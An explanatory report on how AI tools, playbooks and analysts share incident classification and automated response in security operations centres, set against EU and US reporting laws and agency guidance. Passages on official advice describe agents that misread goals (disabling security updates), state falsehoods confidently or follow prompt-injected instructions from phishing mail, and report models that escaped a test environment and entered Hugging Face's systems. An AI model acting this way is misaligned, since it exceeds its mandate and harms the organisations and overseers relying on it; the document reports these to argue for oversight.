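# Human decisions in AI-assisted security operations centres: incident classification and automated response

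## How an alert becomes an incident and a response

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its detection tools produce alerts, which are notices that some activity may be malicious. Analysts spend much of their time working out what each alert means and whether and how to respond. AI systems can now do much of this work, including investigating an alert, returning a verdict on it, and shutting an intruder out before any person has looked. People disagree about how much of this AI should do alone. Regulators, official guidance and many operators reserve some decisions for people, while others think people are too slow or too overloaded for this to work well.

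In an invented but ordinary case, an accounts clerk at a Rotterdam firm has only ever logged in from the Netherlands and Belgium. At 02:40 on a Tuesday, someone logs in to the clerk's account from Brazil with the right password.

### One login, from alert to lockout

The first decision is whether this login should raise an alert, and it comes before any analyst is involved. Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps has a detection for this kind of event. It stores the places each user has worked from and raises an alert when activity comes from somewhere the user has never been, or hasn't been recently. This is weak evidence, because a clerk logging in on holiday looks much like a thief using the clerk's password. Microsoft lists the detection among its "low-fidelity" ones, which may not merit an alert but can still give an investigator some context. If the threshold for an alert is too low, analysts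 spend their time checking harmless logins, but if it is too high, a login with a stolen password raises no alert and nobody later in the process gets a chance to correct the mistake.

The SIEM (security information and event management) system then adds context. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes a SIEM as software that gathers logs from across a network, compares them with a baseline of normal activity, and raises alerts about what stands out. Here the SIEM might link the login to two more records. The first shows that the clerk's own laptop was in use in Rotterdam until six and has been off since. It comes from an endpoint detection and response (EDR) tool, which monitors individual computers for abnormal behaviour and can isolate them. The second shows that three minutes after the login, someone set up a rule that forwards every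 email containing the word "invoice" to an outside address.

Rules that people wrote earlier determine which records are grouped together, so most mistakes at this step also date from earlier. The Australian guidance gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers (the machines that manage user accounts) and so can't see activity on the other two. If the record of the forwarding rule is in a log that nobody collects, the Brazilian login again looks like that of someone on holiday. Collecting every log also causes problems, because the volume makes good rules harder to write and produces more false positives (alerts about harmless activity).

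An analyst then reviews the alert. SOCs commonly sort their analysts into tiers, which *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, do the first review of an alert, called triage, and either close it or pass it on. Tier 2 analysts investigate in depth and deal with what they find. Tier 3 analysts, the most experienced, handle major incidents and look for attacks that no tool has flagged. Tier 4 manages the whole operation.

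What Tier 1 analysts actually check is less well known than one might expect. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, had five of them think aloud through 400 investigations at a commercial SOC. There were 200 distinct alerts, of which 22 came from ten attacks that the researchers had planted. The study sorts evidence into four kinds, and all four apply to the clerk:

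- whether the alert is relevant to this customer in the first place
- what other alerts surround it, or preceded it
- what the internal machine or account has been doing
- evidence of the attack itself, such as a foreign address with a record of abuse

Analysts gathered the third kind in 97% of investigations and each of the others in only about half. They often relied on memory of how such alerts usually turn out, but they investigated further when the attack was real, taking a median of eight actions compared with four for harmless alerts. All five analysts were interns with about three months' experience at one SOC, so the percentages describe only that SOC.

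A phone call may provide the best evidence. For an administrator's login from a new place, Microsoft advises confirming that the login was legitimate and, if that isn't possible, recommending that someone suspend the account or withdraw its privileges. But at 02:40 the clerk is asleep, so the analyst has to decide from what is on the screen.

If the analyst wrongly dismisses the alert, the intruder goes on reading mail. Kersten and colleagues stress that higher tiers see only what Tier 1 passes up, so a wrong dismissal can greatly delay detection and response. In Microsoft's identity product, marking a user as safe also clears the detections against that user and makes the system relearn the user's habits, so it may learn some of the intruder's behaviour as the user's own. A wrong escalation does less harm because it only takes up some of a Tier 2 analyst's time.

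If the alert is escalated, a Tier 2 analyst must classify it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes an event (any observable occurrence involving computing assets), an adverse event (one with a negative consequence) and an incident. An incident actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system without lawful authority, or violates or imminently threatens to violate law or security policy. The login alone was an event, but the forwarding rule makes it an incident because someone without authority is taking the firm's mail. The analyst then assigns a type (account takeover) and a severity, based on factors such as the asset's importance, the data it holds and how easily the firm can recover.

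The severity rating immediately determines who works on a case. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, describes a reference SOC where analysts handle low-, medium- and high-severity incidents themselves and send critical ones to a dedicated team that draws on people outside the SOC. A rating that is too low leaves the clerk's case in a queue while fraudulent invoices go out, and one that is too high takes responders away from a more serious incident.

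The last step is containment, which means limiting the attack, in this case by disabling the account and ending its open sessions. An analyst can do this by hand, or a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform can run a playbook, a predefined sequence of steps for a given type of event. Containment shuts out the intruder if the verdict was right, but stops the clerk from working if it was wrong. Microsoft's training material gives the hypothetical example of a senior executive on a tropical island who has to approve a large last-minute order but can't, because the software has blocked logins from unusual countries. The Australian guidance warns more broadly that a badly configured SOAR platform can misclassify ordinary behaviour as an incident, isolate whatever is involved, and disrupt the organisation's services.

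A team may also choose to leave the account open. Nelson and colleagues note that some organisations steer an attacker into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, to gather more evidence, but advise talking to the legal department first because the attacker may use the extra time to reach other systems.

### Malicious, reportable, worth acting on

Handling an alert involves at least three judgements: whether the alert is about something malicious, whether the event is an incident that the organisation must report, and whether anyone should act on the systems involved. The NIST guide deals separately with declaring an incident, categorising it, notifying outsiders and containing it. The answer can be yes for one judgement and no for another, so whether a machine can make the judgement is a separate question for each.

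At the SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied, analysts dismiss failed attacks on internet-facing machines along with false positives, since the activity is malicious but requires no action. If the clerk really is in Brazil, working there against a company rule that forbids access from abroad, there is no attack, but the breach of acceptable-use policy is still an incident under NIST's definition. Whether either case is reportable depends on the laws that apply to the firm's sector, location and customers, and some of these laws set deadlines. The SOC can act before any of this is settled, for example by disabling the account on suspicion at 02:45 and restoring it at 08:30 when the clerk answers the phone.

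The three judgements also draw on different evidence. Logs may be enough to show that the login was hostile, but they will not usually show whose personal data was in the mailbox, which country's law protects it, or how badly the firm needs that account on the last day of the quarter. A high accuracy score for AI triage therefore measures the first judgement, and it applies to the other two only if the system has the facts they require.

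### Playbooks, scores and agents

"Automation" in a SOC covers three kinds of software. The oldest is the fixed playbook, which might, for example, disable an account if a login comes from a new country and a mail-forwarding rule appears within ten minutes. The same input gives the same action every time, and an auditor can read the logic. But a playbook covers only what its writer foresaw, so this one would miss an intruder who waits eleven minutes to set up forwarding.

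Machine-learning scoring replaces the written condition with an estimate learned from data. Microsoft's sign-in risk, for example, is the probability that a login doesn't come from the account's owner, graded as low, medium or high. Someone still has to decide whether "high" leads to a lockout, a phone call or a place at the top of the queue. Other models learn from analysts' past decisions and close alerts that resemble those the analysts closed. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a rival approach, acknowledges that such systems cut workload with few missed attacks but argues that purely statistical models can fail on new patterns and need a large, constantly maintained history to learn from.

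The rival approach is the AI agent, software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps by itself using tools. Given the clerk's alert, an agent might look up the foreign address, search the mailbox logs, find the forwarding rule, check the laptop, and write up a conclusion that cites what it found. The order of these steps isn't scripted and may differ for the next alert. CORTEX divides this work among several agents modelled on analyst roles. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a design that also selects a response, by weighing the security benefit of each possible action against its harm to the business.

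In practice the kinds mix, as when a score triggers a playbook or an agent calls one. The sophistication of the software is a poor guide to how much it may do. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of IT operations rather than SOCs, grades a system's autonomy by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision, whatever model it uses. By that test, a ten-line playbook that locks accounts at night ranks above a large language model that writes excellent recommendations. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) instead reserves "autonomy" for independent decision-making in unpredictable conditions, which would exclude the playbook. The survey's usage seems more helpful for the question of who decides, because a lockout affects a clerk the same way whichever kind of software causes it.

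### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the system proposes each action and a person approves or rejects it before anything happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. Ghanem (2026) makes the same distinction in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. In Ghanem's version of the second arrangement, a person decides in advance which reversible, limited actions the machine may take, can veto them as they happen, and audits a sample afterwards. Ghanem thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are about which of the two arrangements is meant.

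*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a finer scale of five levels, inspired by the one engineers use for self-driving cars. The scale is a proposed classification, not a survey of what SOCs do. The last column of the table below applies the scale to the clerk.

| Level | What the software does | What analysts do | The clerk's account |
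|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Holds the raw logs | Review, correlate and respond by hand | An analyst finds the login and disables the account |
| 1, AI-assisted | Scores alerts, recommends steps | Decide and act | The alert arrives with a high score and a suggestion |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Prepares the response, then waits for approval of critical actions | Approve or reject | The lockout is ready and waits for a click |
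| 3, conditionally autonomous | Carries out defined tasks, calls analysts in exceptional cases | Supervise and step in | The software locks the account, and an analyst can restore it |
| 4, fully autonomous | Detects, contains, recovers, updates its own detection models | Audit and set policy | The software locks the account, deletes the rule and files the report |

Mohsin and colleagues also offer a formula for how much autonomy a task should get:

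A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Trust rises with the system's explanations and track record and falls with its uncertainty. Human involvement is H = 1 − A. In a made-up example, the clerk's lockout has complexity 0.4 and risk 0.8, and both weights are 0.5. With trust at 0.5, A is 0.7, which the paper assigns to Level 3. If trust drops to 0.2, A falls to 0.52 and the same lockout moves to Level 2, where it needs approval.

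When T reaches 1, the formula's second term becomes zero, so a fully trusted system gets full autonomy however dangerous the task. This won't suit anyone who thinks some actions need a person's approval because of the harm a mistake could do, no matter how good the system's record.

The paper labels Level 3 inconsistently. The heading includes the words "Human-in-the-Loop", although the system at that level acts first and involves analysts only in exceptional cases. The text beneath it describes their role as "human-on-the-loop", and a later passage puts both Levels 2 and 3 on the loop. In Ghanem's terms, Level 2 is in the loop because it waits for approval, and Level 3 is on the loop. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) also applies "human-in-the-loop" to systems in which AI makes the routine decisions and people handle exceptions, so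 the heading is not just a slip. A vendor who promises a human in the loop may therefore mean either kind of system. At 02:45, with nobody at the desk, a system that waits for approval leaves the intruder in the mailbox until an analyst answers, while one that acts first locks the account immediately and leaves it to an analyst to notice if that was wrong.

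## What laws and official guidance ask of people

The main incident-reporting laws make an organisation responsible for classifying and reporting its incidents, but mostly leave it to decide who or what does the work. Official guidance, which is voluntary, does recommend involving a person, mainly before an AI agent takes a high-impact action such as resetting a system or deleting important records. People who work in security often say that regulators require a human to classify incidents. That is wrong as a description of the main reporting laws, although these laws do give organisations good reasons to involve a person even where no rule requires it.

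### Who has to classify an incident

The European Union (2022) adopted the NIS2 Directive for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. The European Commission (2024) added more detailed rules, Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, for digital businesses such as cloud companies, data centres and managed security service providers, which include many SOCs for hire. Financial firms in the EU follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). In the United States, companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclose serious incidents to investors under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. Grid operators follow CIP-008, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Businesses that handle payment cards follow PCI DSS, the card industry's own security standard.

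| Text | Who decides | What starts the clock | Is a person named? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | The organisation | Becoming aware of a significant incident: 24 hours, then 72 | No | Binds through each country's national law |
| Regulation 2024/2690 | The organisation, using criteria it set in advance | As in NIS2 | No individual, but response roles go to "competent employees" | Binds the listed digital businesses directly |
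| DORA | The financial firm | Classifying the incident as major: 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 from awareness | No, but senior management must hear of major incidents | Binds financial firms directly |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company | Deciding that the incident is material: 4 business days | No, but an authorised person signs the filing | Binds companies that file the form |
| NERC CIP-008 | The grid operator | Determining that the incident is reportable: 1 hour | No, but the response plan sets out roles for groups or individuals | Mandatory, with fines |
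| PCI DSS 12.10.3 | Not covered | No reporting deadline | Yes: specific personnel, available at all hours | Binds through contracts with banks and card companies |

Under Article 23 of NIS2, an incident is significant, and so reportable, if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The directive doesn't specify who makes that judgement, but Article 20 requires an organisation's management to approve and oversee its security measures, and managers can be liable for breaches. This makes management responsible for how the organisation handles incidents, whether analysts or software classify them. A member state could add a stricter rule when it turns the directive into national law.

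For digital businesses, the European Commission has replaced some of the judgement about which incidents are significant with numbers. One criterion is a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Other criteria vary by type of business. A managed security service has a significant incident if it is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if more than 5% of its EU users (or a million of them, if that is fewer) have only limited access for over an hour. Software can measure an outage, but it will have more trouble forecasting a loss that hasn't happened yet or judging whether data was compromised by "a suspectedly malicious action", which is another criterion for these services.

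The regulation comes closest to requiring human involvement in its rule on incident handling policies. An organisation's policy must assign the roles of detecting and responding to incidents to "competent employees". In the recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, the European Commission also allows organisations to give security roles to outside providers. A separate rule on classifying events requires only that the organisation assess suspicious events against criteria it set in advance. Together, these rules can be read as letting employees fill the detection role without deciding every case, by setting the rules for a triage system, auditing its verdicts and taking over when it fails, although a national authority could take a stricter view.

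In one respect the regulation encourages automation. Organisations must automate their monitoring as far as feasible, and must keep both false positives and false negatives (real attacks that the tool or analyst misses) to a minimum. An organisation that thinks an "as far as feasible" requirement isn't feasible for it should record why. A SOC therefore owes the authorities an explanation for monitoring its logs by hand, not for automating the work. A firm whose AI wrongly closes a real alert also can't excuse itself by saying it never became aware of the incident, since it may have broken the separate duty to minimise false negatives.

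ENISA (2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, published technical guidance on applying the regulation, with examples of evidence that a business could show. The law firm CMS notes in *EU cybersecurity agency opens consultation on draft NIS2 guidance* that neither the draft nor the final guidance is binding, but that it is meant to help national authorities work out how to supervise. A business that ignores the guidance is therefore not breaking the law, but it may have to explain more to the authorities.

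The SEC's rule involves the hardest judgement of the six. A company must disclose an incident once it decides that the incident is material, which in US securities law means roughly that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Damage to the company's reputation can count as well as lost money. Security logs contain almost none of this information, so a triage system seems unlikely to be able to make the decision with the data such systems now get, although Item 1.05 doesn't forbid it. A person must sign the filing on the company's behalf, but the form doesn't require the signer to have judged whether the incident was material.

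NERC's standard mostly requires a grid operator to have a documented process for identifying, classifying and responding to incidents, including its criteria for distinguishing a reportable incident from an unsuccessful attempt. The operator must also state the roles of the groups or individuals who respond. In principle, the operator could meet the standard with software that applies the criteria, provided it documented the process and could show an auditor that it worked.

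Requirement 12.10.3 of PCI DSS is the only one of the six that clearly requires people. A business must designate specific people to be available around the clock to respond to suspected or confirmed incidents. The requirement doesn't oblige them to classify anything, and it doesn't stop software from acting first. Since March 2025, the standard has also required businesses to use automated mechanisms to review audit logs. A retailer whose software locks accounts at night while an analyst is on call would seem to meet both requirements.

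### When the clock starts

An organisation that lets software classify incidents may also be letting it start a legal deadline. How much this matters depends on the law.

Under NIS2, the deadlines run from the moment the organisation becomes aware of a significant incident. A recital to Regulation 2024/2690 puts that moment after an initial assessment, when the organisation has a reasonable degree of certainty that such an incident has occurred. The first alert about the Rotterdam clerk's login from Brazil wouldn't meet this test, since most alerts like it turn out to be harmless. But suppose an AI agent investigates, finds the rule forwarding invoices to an outsider, and at 02:44 reports an account takeover with high confidence. If the firm normally acts on such reports without checking them, it would struggle to argue that it knew nothing until an analyst arrived at eight. The recital doesn't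 settle whether software can carry out the initial assessment.

In the early warning, due within 24 hours, the organisation need only state whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. Within 72 hours, it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact, along with any technical traces of the attack. Companies that provide trust services, such as electronic signatures, must send this fuller notification within 24 hours if the incident affects those services. The organisation has another month after the notification to send a detailed account that covers the likely cause. A machine could fill in most of the early warning from the alert itself, but the later reports draw on facts from across the business.

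A mistaken early warning also causes fairly little trouble for the organisation that sends it. Under Article 23, notifying doesn't by itself increase the organisation's liability. In the directive's preamble, the European Union asks member states to make sure that reporting doesn't divert people from handling the incident, which is an argument for automating the paperwork. The greater burden falls on the authority that receives the warning, which is supposed to send initial feedback, within 24 hours where possible, even for false alarms.

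Under the two American rules, the reporting deadline runs from the organisation's own decision about the incident. A company must file its Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. The SEC requires companies to make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, so that they can't postpone filing by not deciding. Its example of unreasonable delay is a board committee deliberately putting off its meeting. A grid operator must report an incident within one hour of determining that it is reportable, or by the end of the next calendar day if it was only an attempt to compromise a system the standard covers.

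If software made the determination at three in the morning, the operator would have one hour to send a notice about a possible attack on the grid, while most of its staff were asleep and based on a verdict nobody had checked. It therefore has good reason to have a person confirm the verdict before treating it as a determination. NERC doesn't require this, but the deadline encourages it. The SEC's rule does too, though less strongly.

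### From awareness to first notice under DORA

DORA uses both kinds of starting point. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) contains the criteria for classifying incidents. Bauer Group, in its summary *RTS (EU) 2024/1772*, counts seven:

- clients and financial counterparties affected
- damage to reputation
- downtime
- geographic spread
- loss of data
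- how critical the affected services are
- economic impact

Most of these criteria have thresholds, such as more than two hours' downtime for a service that supports a critical function, or more than €100,000 in costs and losses. An incident is major if it affects critical services and passes at least two of the other thresholds. A successful, malicious and unauthorised entry into the firm's systems counts as affecting critical services, and if it might lead to loss of data, it is major without passing any further threshold. The reason, according to a recital that Eurlexa reproduces, is that an intrusion may have serious consequences even when nobody yet knows its impact.

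A second regulation, the European Commission's delegated regulation of 23 October 2024, sets what the reports must contain and when they are due. A firm must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the firm classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from the classification.

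Suppose the clerk's employer is a payment company, which makes it subject to DORA. The events below are invented, but the deadlines follow the regulation.

| Time | What happens | What it means for the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 02:41 | The SIEM raises an alert about the login | Nothing yet, because the login may be harmless |
| 02:45 | An analyst finds the forwarding rule and disables the account | The firm is aware, so the outer limit is 02:45 on Wednesday |
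| 08:30 | The clerk answers the phone and has never been to Brazil | The login was malicious and unauthorised |
| 10:00 | The incident manager classifies the incident as major | The first notice is due by 14:00 |
| 13:20 | The firm sends the first notice | An intermediate report is due within 72 hours, by 13:20 on Friday |

A final report follows within a month of the intermediate one. If the incident manager had waited until 23:30 to classify the incident, the four hours would have ended at 03:30 on Wednesday, but the outer limit would have brought the deadline forward to 02:45, so the firm would not have had the full four hours.

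Suppose the firm had let an AI agent classify incidents, and the agent had classified this one as major at 02:46. On a plain reading, the first notice would be due at 06:46, before the clerk had confirmed anything. The firm could avoid this by treating the agent's output as a proposal and the incident manager's agreement as the classification. DORA leaves that choice to the firm. It requires the firm to assign roles for different types of incident and to tell senior management about at least the major ones. The firm may outsource the reporting but remains responsible for it.

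The shortcut for intrusions makes this classification easier to automate. In a clear case, an agent could tell from the logs whether the login was malicious, whether it succeeded and whether data was at risk. Outages are harder to automate because the firm may have to estimate how many clients were affected and what the outage will cost, and find out whether customers are complaining in public. Some of that information comes from colleagues outside the SOC.

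### Whether the EU AI Act covers SOC tools

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "High-risk" is a legal category for uses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. People sometimes cite the article as a rule that a person must approve what an AI system does, but it requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations, and requires the design to help overseers stay aware of it. Under a separate article, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

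Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. A system that locks an account immediately could satisfy it, as long as an analyst is actually able to unlock the account or switch the whole system off. A human on the loop, as described in the previous section, can therefore be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

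Most SOC tools probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, which would exclude AI used only to guard a power company's network. Its examples of safety components are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres, so the category is about physical harm if a system fails.

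A recital helps courts interpret a law but isn't binding by itself, and the word "solely" is open to some interpretation. If a tool watches a waterworks' network for intruders and also adjusts the pumps when it finds one, it has a second purpose, and the exclusion might not cover it. Annex III also lists systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour. A tool that scores staff as possible insider threats might fall under that entry if managers use the scores in disciplinary decisions, even if the tool's purpose is security. An ordinary triage agent doesn't closely resemble either tool.

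The Act is even less likely to cover fixed playbooks because, under another recital, its definition of an AI system excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A playbook that disconnects a hospital's computers at night could therefore do serious damage without being covered, while a language model that only drafts advice would at least meet the definition.

The high-risk duties haven't started. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force a few days earlier postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

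### What the security agencies advise

Government security agencies ask for more human involvement than legislators do, and they have asked for more as the software has changed from playbooks to AI agents. Their advice is mostly about response actions and covers little about who classifies an incident.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's 2025 guidance on SIEM and SOAR platforms has a section on the risks of automating responses, chiefly the mistaken isolation of harmless systems. To prepare for these risks, security staff choose which parts of the response to automate, engineers design the automation, developers check what it might do to the organisation's own software, and lawyers or compliance staff look for regulatory consequences. The guidance doesn't call for anyone to approve each action as it happens, which in effect puts people on the loop, with most of their decisions made in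 advance.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers SOAR platforms usually unsuitable for organisations that have no SIEM, have only recently set one up, or lack an experienced security team. A SOAR platform acts on the SIEM's output, so mistakes in the logs and rules lead to mistaken actions. The executive version of the agency's guidance recommends getting the SIEM to alert accurately first, and adds that automated actions can interfere with both human responders and normal business. Both versions treat automation as a complement to human responders, not a replacement. The agency also sees benefits in automatic responses, saying they free staff for harder problems and match the speed of attackers who automate their own work.

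Guidance for operational technology (OT), the computer systems that control physical processes such as power grids and factories, is stricter. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other US and foreign agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the system's response. If an AI system updates the logic that controls a machine, they recommend safety thresholds or other points at which a person has to step in.

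CISA and its partners give several reasons for this:

- Operators know things about the plant that the AI doesn't.
- People can notice and correct the AI's errors.
- Operators who stay involved keep the skills they will need in an emergency.
- Operators who take part in decisions come to trust the system.
- When AI controls equipment directly, a problem can get worse before anyone notices it.

Unusually, the third reason would apply even to an AI system that made no mistakes, because operators would still have to run the plant by hand if the system went down. The agencies also want a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

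These principles cover AI in industrial systems generally, such as a model that predicts when a pump will need repair, and only partly concern security operations. They don't reject automatic defence everywhere. The agencies' account of how AI fits into an industrial company lists "autonomous defense" among the uses in its business networks, which sit above the machinery. A SOC at a power company could follow the principles by letting software lock office accounts but requiring human approval for any action that affects a turbine. It could also ignore them, since the document describes every action taken under it as voluntary.

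The broadest request for human approval comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They say a person should approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Their examples of such actions are system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs, the system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it.

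The agencies' main reason is that a wrong or unexpected decision could do serious damage, especially if it is hard to reverse. They also explain why agents in particular might make such decisions. Agents can misinterpret an ambiguous goal, or pursue it in a way that defeats its purpose, as when an agent assigned to keep a server running turns off security updates to avoid restarts. They can produce false statements in confident language. Attackers can plant instructions in a phishing email that an agent will read (prompt injection), or craft inputs that make it misclassify something. Long chains of automated decisions also make it hard to work out afterwards what went wrong and who was responsible.

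Prompt injection is a particular problem for a SOC because an agent that investigates attacks reads text that attackers wrote, including emails, file names and web addresses. An approval step would at least give a person a chance to question an agent's request to unlock a suspicious account. However, the agencies support their reasons mostly with plausible scenarios, such as a procurement agent with too much access to financial systems. They give no figures for how often agents make harmful decisions or how often human reviewers catch them.

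The guidance also leaves each organisation to define "high-impact" by rating actions on their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Locking the clerk's account at 02:45 would probably rate as low, since an analyst can restore it in minutes. Disconnecting the server that handles every employee's login would rate as high. The agencies also want an uncertain agent to stop and refer the matter to a person. This is a safe default for an agent that approves invoices, but it is harder to apply to security work, because an agent that stops when unsure whether to shut out an intruder leaves the intruder with access until a person responds.

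On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated much of this advice in a notice about an incident at OpenAI. OpenAI had been testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks with the usual safeguards turned off. To get the test solution, the models broke out of their testing environment, partly through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. The directorate concluded that organisations shouldn't assume agents will always behave as intended. It recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and a way to review, audit and if necessary reverse whatever an agent does.

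This is better evidence than an invented scenario because it shows that capable agents can go well beyond the limits of a task. It is weaker evidence about defensive agents in a SOC, because their task is to investigate alerts and, as the directorate acknowledges, safeguards would normally be on. The directorate still expects agents to become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defence, and encourages organisations to start with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy as they gain confidence in them.

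### Rules that provide for automatic response

Some official texts call for machines to act without human approval. The best-known is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies must use it, and the set of controls they start from depends on how much harm a breach of the system could do. Its use is voluntary for everyone else.

Even the least sensitive federal systems must respond automatically to repeated failed logins, for instance by locking the account or delaying the next attempt. The agency chooses how many failed attempts trigger the response. Lockouts happen every day without anyone approving each one, yet hardly anyone thinks of them as security decisions made by a machine. For the most sensitive systems, another control requires an automatic response, such as a shutdown or restart, when the system detects that someone has tampered with its software or data.

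Other controls are optional additions. One makes the system disable itself entirely when it detects certain violations. NIST tells agencies to consider whether this would conflict with their plans for staying in operation, a concern about disruption similar to the Australian agency's concern about SOAR platforms. Another control calls for notifying the response team of a suspicious event and automatically taking the least disruptive action that would end it. NIST explains that this action can be just a request for a human response, so an agency can use the control to put a person either in the loop or on the loop.

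The EU's DORA regulation also explicitly allows banks and other financial firms to contain attacks automatically, provided they manage the risk. Under Article 9, the techniques they may use to protect their networks include automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during a cyberattack. The same regulation requires these firms to classify and report their incidents.

NIST's controls and the agencies' advice on agents conflict less than they appear to, because both have people decide beforehand what the machine may do alone. NIST's controls mostly concern a trigger and an action that someone has written down, so an agency can test the response before relying on it. An AI agent's steps aren't fixed in advance, so the 2026 guidance calls for approval at the moment of action if the stakes are high. All of these texts would allow locking the clerk's account under a fixed rule. An AI agent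 that decided by itself to shut down a control server at a power station would go against the advice of every agency mentioned here, but none of the six reporting texts would forbid it.

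## The case for keeping the decision with people

The main reporting laws don't require a person to classify incidents, so operators who insist on one do so for other reasons. Few of them object to AI itself. In Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, Dan Petrillo of the security firm BlueVoyant wants AI to sort alerts, gather evidence and recommend responses, while people make the decisions and are accountable for them. The literature review *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

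Four arguments support this position:

1. Whether an alert is an incident, and which response is worth its cost, often depends on facts about the business. Analysts know these facts or can ask about them, but the logs don't contain them. So an analyst should decide.
2. Some responses do damage that nobody can undo in time, and automatic systems sometimes respond to harmless activity. A person who checks first can prevent some of these mistakes. So a person should approve such responses beforehand.
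3. Boards, customers and regulators expect a named person to answer for how the organisation handled an incident. Nobody can properly answer for a decision that no person made. So a person should make it.
4. Machine-learning tools are open to manipulation, according to Boughton and Reid's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, so an attacker who misled one could turn its responses against the organisation unless a person checked them first.

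### Facts that aren't in the logs

Suppose the Rotterdam clerk is in São Paulo for a wedding, and a manager has agreed to some work from there. The new forwarding rule sends invoices to an outside accountant the firm hired last week. The logs look just like an account takeover, but a colleague who knew about the trip and the accountant would close the alert in seconds.

Some practitioners recognise this problem. In Boughton and Reid's survey of security professionals, one respondent called AI "good at patterns, bad at context", and another described the chaos after a tool wrongly flagged an important person for phishing. These are remarks by individuals, so they don't show how often context decides a case, or that analysts handle such cases better than software.

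The argument also assumes that the analyst has the missing facts. An analyst inside the firm may have heard about the wedding, but one at a hired SOC that watches fifty companies probably hasn't, and the manager who approved the trip is asleep at 02:45. The interns whom Kersten and colleagues observed relied heavily on their memory of how similar alerts had turned out, but software can also learn that kind of context.

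Software can also obtain some business context. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), an opinion piece that promotes this kind of product, describes a suspicious connection to a customer's cloud account. An AI tool from the vendor Exaforce traced the connection to a home internet address in a workspace that employees shared, and the customer's team then confirmed the harmless explanation. An agent that could read travel bookings and supplier records might have cleared the clerk in the same way.

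Many organisations can't yet give an agent that much information. In Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a survey of 100 security leaders by a company that sells AI agents, 84% said their current tools couldn't reach all their log data, and 57% distrusted agents because they might act on incomplete data. An analyst using the same tools is missing the same data, but can phone someone to ask. The context argument is therefore strongest for an analyst who works inside the business and has time to ask, and fairly weak for an outsider who can only use the tools.

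### Harm that nobody can undo in time

An analyst can restore a locked account in a minute, but that doesn't undo the effects of the lockout. If the account belongs to a clerk who was due to release the payroll at 03:00, everyone gets paid late even if the account works again at 08:30. Other actions can't be reversed at all. Restarting a computer, for example, erases any evidence held only in its memory.

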